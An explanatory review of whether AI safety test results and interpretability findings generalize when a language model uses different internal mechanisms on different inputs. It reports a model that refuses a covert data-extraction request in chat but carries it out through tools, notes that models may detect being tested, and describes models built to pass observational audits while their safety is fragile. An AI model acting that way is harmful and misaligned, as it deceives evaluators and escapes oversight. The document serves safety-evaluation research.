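# Whether safety evidence generalizes when a model uses different mechanisms on different inputs

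## Background on testing models and looking inside them

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, asked the language model Llama-3.1-70B to output all the user records in an unsecured database and leave no traces. In chat, the model refused, citing unauthorized access. When the researchers supplied database tools and told the model to use them, it called the tool that extracts the records in response to the same request.

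An evaluator who tried the request only in chat would have correctly recorded a refusal, but that result would not have held for the model with tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) and *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) document similar gaps between what models refuse in words and what they do through tools. The general question is how far evidence that a model is safe on some inputs supports conclusions about other inputs, where it may produce its answers in a different way.

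Developers and regulators rely on safety evidence to decide whether a model is fit for release. Most of it is behavioural evidence, which comes from the model's outputs on given inputs. Mechanistic evidence comes from the model's mechanisms, the internal computations that turn a given input into an output.

### Why a safety test always extrapolates

Nobody can test a language model on everything a user might type. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests.

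*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to conditions that the test did not include, and gives three requirements for that inference. There must be enough trials to tell a real difference from noise, the test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use, and a pass must reflect a property of the model that extends beyond the prompts in the test. Adding more prompts of the same sort reduces noise but does not help meet the third requirement. For example, even ten thousand chat prompts may not exercise what the model does when it uses tools.

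Test inputs also differ from real ones by design. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that evaluators write prompts by hand, generate them synthetically, or pick difficult ones from real traffic. This is reasonable because severe failures may be too rare to turn up in ordinary traffic, but it creates a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in the test and the mix the model later receives. Models can also sometimes infer that they are being tested, which makes the test itself an unusual setting. Williams and colleagues try to narrow the gap by taking conversations from an earlier model's users and having the new model write the next reply. This is closer to real use, but it still relies on past users as a guide to future ones.

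An input region is a set of inputs that share some feature, such as a format, topic, level of difficulty or setting. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes a problem for testing in which a feature appears in at most a small fraction ε of test inputs but in at least a much larger fraction δ of deployment inputs. Suppose one test prompt in a thousand comes with tools attached, but half of all prompts do after release. A test of a thousand prompts would then contain about one prompt with tools, so a good average score would be compatible with almost any behaviour on such prompts.

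### How a language model turns text into a prediction

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-experts how a language model generates text. The model splits the text into tokens, sometimes in odd ways. One version of Llama-3.1-70B, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a series of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks the next token from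 that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for each further token.

Each layer has two main parts. One processes each position separately, and the other, called attention, lets a position take in information from earlier positions. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head gives every earlier position a weight, then copies some of the information from the positions with the most weight.

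A small example shows what heads can do. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The natural next word is "Mary". Predicting it is a task that researchers call indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They describe a simple method that is enough to get the answer:

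1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues matched the steps to groups of heads. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for the subject, John) steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name Mover Heads act at the final word, "to", and copy whichever name they attend to, which by now is "Mary".

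### Circuits, ablation and patching

Those heads and the connections between them are an example of a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the model as a graph. The nodes are components, the edges are the paths along which one component affects another, and a circuit is a smaller graph inside the whole. A circuit is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by interfering with the model.

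The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes or replaces part of the model's internal activity to see what depends on it. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is crude because later components may rely on a typical non-zero value. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Researchers therefore need to choose the reference set carefully. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the average would contain no information about a repeated name. To test a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness.

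Ablation can understate how much a component normally contributes. GPT-2 small also has Backup Name Mover Heads, which normally do not carry the answer but take over when researchers ablate the regular ones. Ablating the regular heads therefore does less damage than their normal role would suggest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this arrangement to an OR gate, where either input is enough by itself.

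Activation patching is more selective. Instead of deleting an activation, the researcher replaces it with the activation from the same place in the model's run on another prompt. In the IOI case it could go like this:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is "John", and save the activations.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, where the answer is "Mary", but overwrite one activation, say the output of a Name Mover Head at the final word, with the saved one.
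3. See whether the probabilities move from "Mary" towards "John".

If they do, that activation carries information about who receives the apple. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of the method. One is to copy an activation from a prompt that produces a behaviour into a prompt that doesn't, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The other is to copy in the opposite direction, which tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

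The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. The two sentences above open with the same names in the same order, so patching identifies components that track who gives and who receives. Replacing Mary and John with Alice and Bob would identify where the model represents the names themselves. Patching misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that detects that a name should come next, even if that component is important.

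### Directions and probes

An activation is a list of numbers, often thousands, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which a property varies, such as how harmful a request is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives the usual formal definition, in which a direction is a vector v of length one, and an activation's projection, its dot product with v, measures how far the activation lies along v.

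A common way to find a direction is to average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. In a made-up example with two dimensions, if harmful requests average (4, 3) and harmless ones average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (2, 1) then has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 onto that direction.

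Researchers can narrow both interventions to a single direction. To ablate a direction r from an activation x, they compute x − (x·r)r. In the example, this turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto r is zero. To patch along a direction, they replace the projection with its value from another prompt and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. In the example, the two averages have projections of 4.8 and −0.2, so a simple probe could call a request harmful if its projection is above the midpoint, 2.3. It would narrowly pass the new request. Probes take little compute to run and are well suited to monitoring, but a working probe establishes only that the information is present. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that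 probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. The model may not use the information the probe detects, and finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

Researchers often score probes and other detectors by AUROC (AUC in some papers), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If three harmful requests score 5, 4 and 2, and two harmless ones score 3 and 1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with an AUROC of 1.0 can still miss every harmful request if someone sets the alarm threshold too high.

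### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose a model gets all hundred IOI sentences in a test right, but every sentence begins with the person who will receive the object, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The result is solid behavioural evidence that the model completes sentences of this form correctly. But the model could produce these answers either by discarding the repeated name or by copying the first name in the sentence. Copying the first name would fail on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", where it gives "John". A behavioural test can therefore distinguish the two methods if the evaluator thinks to include a sentence on which they give different answers.

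The main reason to look inside a model is that mechanistic evidence can distinguish between mechanisms that give identical outputs on the inputs under study. For example, if an evaluator ablates the components that detect repetition and the answers get worse, the model was relying on repetition. If the answers don't change, and no backup component has taken over, the model was probably using a different mechanism.

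Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results apply only to the prompts used in the experiment. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual methods for finding a circuit score the importance of each connection on each example, average the scores over the whole dataset and return one circuit. This procedure treats every example as using the same mechanism, and no later step checks whether that is true.

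Sharkey and colleagues set a more ambitious standard. They count a network's decision-making as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Knowing that a model discards repeated names gives a reason to expect correct answers on untested sentences, which a list of a hundred correct answers does not give by itself. The prediction holds only for sentences on which the model still uses that mechanism.

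### What counts as a mechanism switch

A mechanism switch occurs when a model, with its weights fixed, uses a different mechanism to produce its output as the input changes. For example, a model might choose a name by ruling out repeated names in short sentences, but copy the most recent name in a paragraph with ten names. Its answers might stay correct in both cases, and then its outputs would not reveal the switch.

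Further training can also change how a model does a task, but it alters the weights and in effect produces a different model. Evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one, even on identical prompts. In contrast, a model can switch mechanisms between inputs while its weights stay the same. Rodríguez and colleagues make the right comparison for finding such a switch, because they keep the weights and the content of the request fixed and vary only the channel (chat or tools).

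Random sampling can also be mistaken for a real difference between input regions. A model usually draws each token from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next, even though the computation behind the first token is the same both times. Testers can separate the two by repeating each prompt many times or always taking the most probable token. Long replies make this harder because each token the model draws becomes part of its next input, so one word drawn early on can move the rest of the reply into a region where the model uses a different mechanism.

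The hardest alternative to rule out is that a single mechanism is responding to different content. Changing Mary to Alice in the IOI sentence changes the output and many activations, but the Name Mover Heads still copy whichever name they attend to. A difference in outputs or activations is therefore not enough to show that the model has switched mechanisms. For the database request, outputs alone can't show whether the model uses one mechanism for refusal in chat and another with tools, or a single mechanism whose signal falls below some threshold when tools are present.

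The term "mechanism" is loose. One could call a whole network a single mechanism with many branches, or count almost every prompt as using a different one, since hardly any two produce exactly the same activations. For safety, the useful level of description is the one at which the evaluator's argument works. If the argument is that a certain circuit produces refusals, the question is whether that circuit still produces them on other inputs. Researchers check this with a transfer test, in which they take a circuit, direction or probe from one input region and see whether it still works on another. Success is evidence that the part they identified still plays the same role. Failure suggests that the model has switched mechanisms but doesn't prove it, because a probe may have relied on a correlate of the property, and that correlate may be missing from the new region.

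## When results on tested inputs support conclusions about others

Suppose a model has several mechanisms for a task and each input runs one of them. Mechanism k handles a share pₖ of the test inputs and a share qₖ of the inputs after release, and it fails (gives an output the evaluator counts as unsafe) on a fraction rₖ of the inputs it handles. Random test inputs then estimate the first of these two sums, but the second is the actual risk:

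test failure rate = Σ pₖrₖ

deployment failure rate = Σ qₖrₖ

Σ means the sum over all the mechanisms. Both sums contain the same failure rates and differ only in their weights.

The first sum supports conclusions about the second if the test exercised every mechanism that matters enough times to measure its failure rate, and if each mechanism fails equally often in testing and in deployment. The evaluator can then set an upper limit on the deployment failure rate without knowing what share of inputs each mechanism handles there, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. For example, if no mechanism fails on more than 0.1% of its inputs, the model as a whole doesn't either.

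If the second assumption is false, and mechanism k fails at some other rate sₖ after release, the gap between the two failure rates has two parts:

gap = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)rₖ + Σ qₖ(sₖ − rₖ)

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) derives the same split for image classifiers, with object classes in place of mechanisms. The first part comes from the change in the mix of mechanisms, and an evaluator who knew which mechanism the model used on each input could correct for it by reweighting the test results. Reweighting can't correct for the second part, which comes from mechanisms behaving differently in the new setting.

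In real models, several mechanisms may contribute to one output, so inputs don't divide so neatly by mechanism. The formula still works if we count each combination as a separate mechanism, but then there are many more mechanisms to test.

### Three thousand clean tests

An evaluator runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^3000, which drops below 5% once r is above about 0.1%. The evaluator can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate for inputs drawn from the same mix as the test.

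Now suppose that the model has two mechanisms and the first never fails. The second fails on 20% of the inputs it handles, which make up only 1 in 10,000 test inputs but 1 in 20 deployment inputs, perhaps because it runs when a prompt comes with tools. The chance that none of 3,000 tests uses the second mechanism is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. Even a test that does use it will usually pass, so the chance of seeing no failures is higher, about 94%. The deployment failure rate is 1/20 × 20% = 1%, ten times the upper bound.

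The evaluator would need about 150,000 tests of the same sort for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the evaluator had inputs known to run the second mechanism, 14 tests would be enough, because the chance of 14 passes in a row is 0.8^14, or about 4%. But this requires a way to find such inputs.

Knowing how far the mix of mechanisms might change gives only a weak guarantee here. The second mechanism's share grows by a factor of 500 between test and deployment, so the change in mix can multiply the failure rate by at most 500. Multiplying the 0.1% upper bound on the test failure rate by 500 guarantees only that the deployment failure rate is below 50%.

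Another remedy is to make the test mix resemble the deployment mix. Williams and colleagues in effect do this by replaying past users' conversations with a new model. In the example, 3,000 conversations from the deployment mix would include about 150 that run the second mechanism, and about 30 failures. Williams and colleagues tested their method on four GPT-5-series releases, and for GPT-5.4 they made their predictions without knowing the outcomes. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the rates after release much better than the baselines did. This is some of the most direct evidence that test results can predict behaviour in real use.

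Replaying conversations works less well for rare failures, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. If the second mechanism handled one deployment input in a million, a replay of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it, yet a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce about 200 failures daily. Failures can also be rare within a single prompt, because the model chooses its words partly by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a harmful reply from a "safe" model was rare but likely enough to occur at the scale of deployment.

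### Whether the mechanism has to stay the same

A test result can fail to carry over to other inputs even when the mechanism stays the same, and it can carry over when the mechanism changes, though the worked example might suggest otherwise.

In indirect object identification, the rule that discards any repeated name works as well for Alice and Bob as for Mary and John. The mechanism and the behaviour both stay the same, as an evaluator would hope. But in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was hungry, so John gave an apple to", both names occur twice, so the rule discards both and has nothing left to output. The mechanism is the same, but this sentence is outside the range where it gives right answers, so its failure rate in the formula changes.

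A model can switch mechanisms between inputs and still behave equally well. For example, it might refuse requests as reliably with tools as in chat, but through a different mechanism. An evaluator who tested only chat and concluded that the model was safe with tools would be right, but partly by luck. The chat results would support that conclusion only if there were a separate reason to expect the two mechanisms to produce the same behavior, such as training that rewarded refusals in both settings.

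In the last combination, both the mechanism and the behaviour change, as in the example of the 3,000 clean tests. So evidence that a mechanism is still in use helps, but the evaluator also needs to know where that mechanism stops working. For instance, someone who knows the rule about repeated names can predict the failure on the "hungry" sentence without running the model.

### A bound that ignores mechanisms

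Learning theory offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on mechanisms at all. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one distribution, the source, and then work on another, the target. Their example is a spam filter that moves to a new user. Refusal fits the same framework if one treats it as sorting requests into two classes, refuse and comply. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is

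target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The term λ, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of the type under study can reach. The term d is a divergence between the source and target distributions. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target.

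The proof is short. Call the classifier under test h and the best joint classifier h*.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

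Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

The bound is usually too loose to use because d depends on the worst pair of classifiers, which may be very different from the one under test. In the worked example, two classifiers that disagree on exactly the inputs that run the second mechanism would disagree on 0.01% of test inputs and 5% of deployment inputs. That pair alone raises the bound to about 5%, although the real failure rate is 1%. The bound can be far looser for neural networks, which are flexible enough that some pair may agree on every test input and disagree on every deployment input. In that case ½d equals 1, and the bound doesn't rule out the model being wrong on every deployment input.

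Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, construct a case like this with a few simple classifiers of circles and squares, and describe such bounds as usually vacuous in real settings. *ODD* (2025) adds that the divergence is hard to estimate. And λ depends on the correct answers for target inputs, which the evaluator typically doesn't have. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that some classifier does well on both distributions.

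Training a model to ignore which distribution an input comes from may shrink d, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it can also raise λ, because the model may need that information to answer correctly. For instance, a request to delete a file may call for more care when the model can actually delete it.

Rosenfeld and Garg get a more useful bound on error by considering only the model under test. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. They assume that, from source to target, the model's disagreement with the correct labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. Across many image benchmarks, the bound held almost every time and stayed informative when accuracy dropped by as much as 70%. The method needs a sample of target inputs, though not their correct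 labels, so it can't bound error in an input region that nobody anticipated. Rosenfeld and Garg note that bounding error under distribution shift is impossible without assumptions.

### Models with equal scores

A related problem arises in training, where the same procedure can produce different models that get the same test score but solve the task in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

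Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, using made-up values, β = 0.5 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.4 per day with D = 10 days both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak, about 23% of the population is ill at once in the first and about 40% in the second.

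D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these images. The copies varied much less on brightened images, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

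The team also used the language model BERT to train 100 versions of a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. To see how much each version relied on gender stereotypes, the team measured how closely its associations between gender and occupation correlated with US employment statistics. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some versions therefore relied much more than others on a shortcut, a rule that works on familiar inputs by using a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer.

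These experiments compare different models on the same inputs, so they don't show one model switching mechanisms between inputs. They are still relevant because an evaluator has only one of the models that training could have produced. A good score doesn't show which of those models the evaluator has, so it can't support a prediction that depends on knowing which one it is.

Two papers have found something similar in language model safety. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran the same prompts many times and found that models with comparable safety scores can fail at such different rates that their expected number of failures in deployment differs by a factor of ten or more. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that this kind of testing changes which models look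 most reliable. Both kept the prompts fixed, so their results are about rare failures on familiar inputs and don't show how the models would respond to a distribution shift.

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that got the same verdict as a safe original on every audit that only observes a model, including one that used a probe. But the altered models' safe behavior broke down much more easily when the researchers interfered with their activations. The researchers call this difference the audit gap. They prove that such models can exist but don't claim that ordinary training produces them.

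### Accuracy on the line

A year after the underspecification experiments, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported much more encouraging results in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. When the two scores were plotted against each other on suitably rescaled axes, the models often fell almost on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected imitation of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance. For models tested on satellite photographs from later years than their training data, it accounted for 98.4%.

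Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. The domain-adaptation bound can't account for this predictability, since it allows precise predictions only when the scores on the original and shifted data must be nearly equal.

The pattern had exceptions. On tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The pattern was also weaker on CIFAR-10 images with random noise added, where the line accounted for only 44% of the variance. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, the line accounted for 93%.

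These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. The line describes models whose accuracies vary widely, so a spread of two or three points among models with the same standard score barely affects it. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost identical standard scores, so their results show only that spread. Drawing the line requires first testing other models on the shifted data, so it helps predict how a new model will do in a known setting but helps much less with a setting that no one has tested.

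The averages behind the line can hide subsets of inputs on which the pattern reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for such subsets. On chest X-rays from a new source, accuracy on familiar and new images had a correlation of 0.86 across models. But within a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse on these. The models that improved overall got worse on patients with certain conditions, such as those affecting the lining of the lungs.

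A search for images that produce a reversal might find one in any dataset, so Salaudeen and colleagues kept some models out of the search and used them for the final check. Neither random subsets nor the images that models most often got wrong showed the same reversal. The size of the effect varied. In a collection of pictures in different artistic styles, they found the reversal only in subsets of less than a tenth of the data.

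Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular benchmarks are poor tests of shortcuts. A shortcut does not lower a model's accuracy if the misleading feature still accompanies the right answer after the shift. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and under those conditions the strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data should disappear. If they are right, a strong correlation is partly a sign that the shifted data did not test the models' shortcuts.

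All of this evidence is about classifier accuracy, and it is unclear how closely refusals or other safety behaviour in language models follow the same patterns. But the problem with averages applies to any score. If a new model refuses more often in chat and less often with tools, its overall refusal rate can go up while it becomes more dangerous to deploy as an agent. Separate scores for each input region would show the drop in refusals with tools.

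### When claims about mechanisms generalize

Mechanistic findings raise the same question as test scores, since researchers also obtain them from a limited sample. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers when a finding about one language model justifies a claim about another. He lists five respects in which two models' mechanisms might correspond:

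- function, or whether the components do the same job
- development, or whether they appear at the same point in training
- position, or whether they sit in similar layers
- relation, or whether they interact with other components in the same way
- configuration, or whether they correspond to similar regions or structures among the weights

Trott argues that two circuits must at least perform the same function to count as the same, and that the other four criteria can strengthen the case. Two models can do the same job in different ways, much as different species can evolve different solutions to one problem.

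He tried part of this scheme on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He looked for them in nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. The heads appeared at about the same time in all four sizes, after around 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), but the layers in which they appeared varied much more. A claim about when such heads form would therefore have carried over well from one model to another, but a claim about where they form would not.

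Trott's account is about transfer between models, whereas a mechanism switch happens within one, though he mentions in a footnote that prompts could be a further source of variation. If one adapts his scheme to a single finished model, position and development matter less, because a given head stays in the same layer and has only one training history. Function and relation still matter, because an evaluator would want to know whether the head does the same job on new inputs and works with the same other heads. Researchers test this when they try a circuit on a new set of prompts.

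Trott made a small comparison of this kind, measuring the heads on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and found that they behaved very consistently across stories. This is mildly encouraging, but ten English stories are a narrow range of inputs. He also measured only where the heads attend, so they could still affect the model's output differently from one story to another.

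## Why a model learns several ways to do one task

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs match the training data, regardless of how the model computes them. If two rules give the same answers on that data, nothing in the data favours the rule the developers intended, and the model can learn parts of both.

### Shortcuts and their exceptions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of neural network failures under the name shortcut learning. In its simplest example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it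 on new pictures with the same layout can't show which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been relying on location.

The same thing happens with real data. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

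*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons why models learn shortcuts even when the data also contain the relevant features. A label gives the right answer without the reason for it. The shortcut is often easier to learn than the relevant features, and it can be less noisy. The survey's running example is a classifier that should separate waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance but relies on whether the background is water or land.

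A model can end up with several mechanisms because a shortcut rarely fits all the data. Suppose the background matches the bird in 9,500 of 10,000 training pictures. A model that uses the background gets those right, so they do little to change it, and training works mainly on the other 500. The model can get those right by learning what the birds look like or by memorising the exceptions, which the survey notes very large models can do. New pictures would expose memorisation, because the model would fail on exceptions it hadn't seen. But if the model has learned to recognise birds in unusual settings, even a perfect score won't show whether it still uses the background in ordinary ones. Safety training could have a similar result if nearly all its harmful requests came as chat messages, since a rule that works only in chat would fit them too.

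A model with several mechanisms for one task may apply different rules to different inputs, or it may run several mechanisms at once and add their effects. A faulty mechanism may also influence the output more than a sound one does. Researchers have studied an example of each of these cases by intervening on models' activations.

### Different rules for different sums

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and reported similar results for three other models. By patching in activations from other sums, such as "21 + 17 =", they found a circuit that preserved 96% of the model's performance.

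Most of this circuit's computation happens in neurons, the units in the part of each layer that processes each position separately. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly it responds to the input. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5% of each layer's total, were enough to produce correct answers. Many respond to simple patterns. For example, one responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range, while others respond when the first number is even. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types, which they call heuristics, and found no general method for adding or subtracting.

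To test whether the heuristics mattered, researchers set all the neurons associated with one heuristic to zero and measured accuracy on sums that fit the heuristic and on sums that didn't. Accuracy on the matching sums fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most heuristics, it fell more on the matching sums than on the others, so different sums depend on different neurons.

However, removing a heuristic did less damage than it should have if each sum relied on only one. Nikankin and colleagues give two explanations: some neurons fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern, and each sum draws on several heuristics at once. In a second experiment, they took one sum at a time and ablated neurons from all the heuristics that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

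The set of active rules changes gradually from one problem to the next. A rule for results between 150 and 180 would apply to "226 − 68" and "226 − 60" but not to "226 − 20", while a rule for even first numbers would apply to all three. There is no single boundary where the model switches methods, so an evaluator would have to cover many overlapping patterns.

Knowing which heuristics apply isn't enough to predict the answer. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect completions, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, from patterns a person can recognise. The models they studied process a number such as 226 as one token, so a model that processes digits separately might do arithmetic differently.

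### Several mechanisms that add up

A model's score for each possible next token is roughly a sum of contributions from its components, so several weak mechanisms can together produce a confident answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found this in prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

Some attention heads attend to the subject, the Colosseum, and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation, "country", and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Suppose Italy, Rome and Spain are the only candidates, and each group of heads adds 2 points to each of the two it promotes. Either group alone would give Italy a probability of 47%, tied with Rome or Spain. Together they give Italy 4 points and the others 2 each, which raises Italy's probability to 79%.

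Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads, which use both the subject and the relation, and neurons that together promote many answers of the right kind. The subject heads can promote irrelevant answers. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still promotes "basketball".

Most of this evidence comes from attribution, which calculates how much each component adds to the score of each token. The researchers also intervened on the model by cutting each mechanism's direct path to the output. They left its effects on later components intact, because those components might otherwise compensate, as the backup heads do in indirect object identification. For all eight relations they report, cutting any one of the four mechanisms raised the loss, which means the model gave the right answer less probability.

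How much the loss rose depended heavily on the question. For prompts about which country a landmark is in, removing the subject heads raised loss by 250%, and removing the relation heads raised it by 710%. For prompts about the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads raised loss by only 11%. The relative importance of the mechanisms can therefore differ between kinds of input, even when all of them contribute.

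The study used 106 prompts and mainly one model, Pythia-2.8b, and it describes its boundaries between types of head as somewhat arbitrary. Relation heads often favoured the correct answer in the larger Pythia-6.9b, but generally didn't in Pythia-2.8b. The details may therefore not carry over to other models.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied a case where the balance between mechanisms changes with the input. A model reads a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers "Who loves pie?" Earlier studies of lists with two or three pairs found good evidence that models find the answer by its position. In this example, pie is in the second pair, so the answer is the second name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of 20 groups.

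They designed pairs of prompts on which different mechanisms would give different answers. A simplified version works like this. The original prompt lists four people and what they love (Ann: ale, Joe: jam, Pete: pie, Tim: tea) and asks what Tim loves. The other prompt changes the list (Joe: ale, Ann: pie, Pete: jam, Tim: tea) and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the original, just before the layer where the model looks up the answer. The new answer then indicates what kind of information the activation carried:

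- "jam" if it carried a position (the second pair)
- "ale" if it carried the name in the question (Ann)
- "pie" if it carried a pointer to the answer itself

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The model needs the pointer because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so the activation at "Tim" can't record what Tim loves. To answer a question such as "Who loves tea?", the model therefore needs another way to retrieve the name.

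They also checked that they had copied a pointer and not the finished answer. When the second prompt's answer was "cod", which was not in the original list, copying the activation did not make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later, after the lookup, did.

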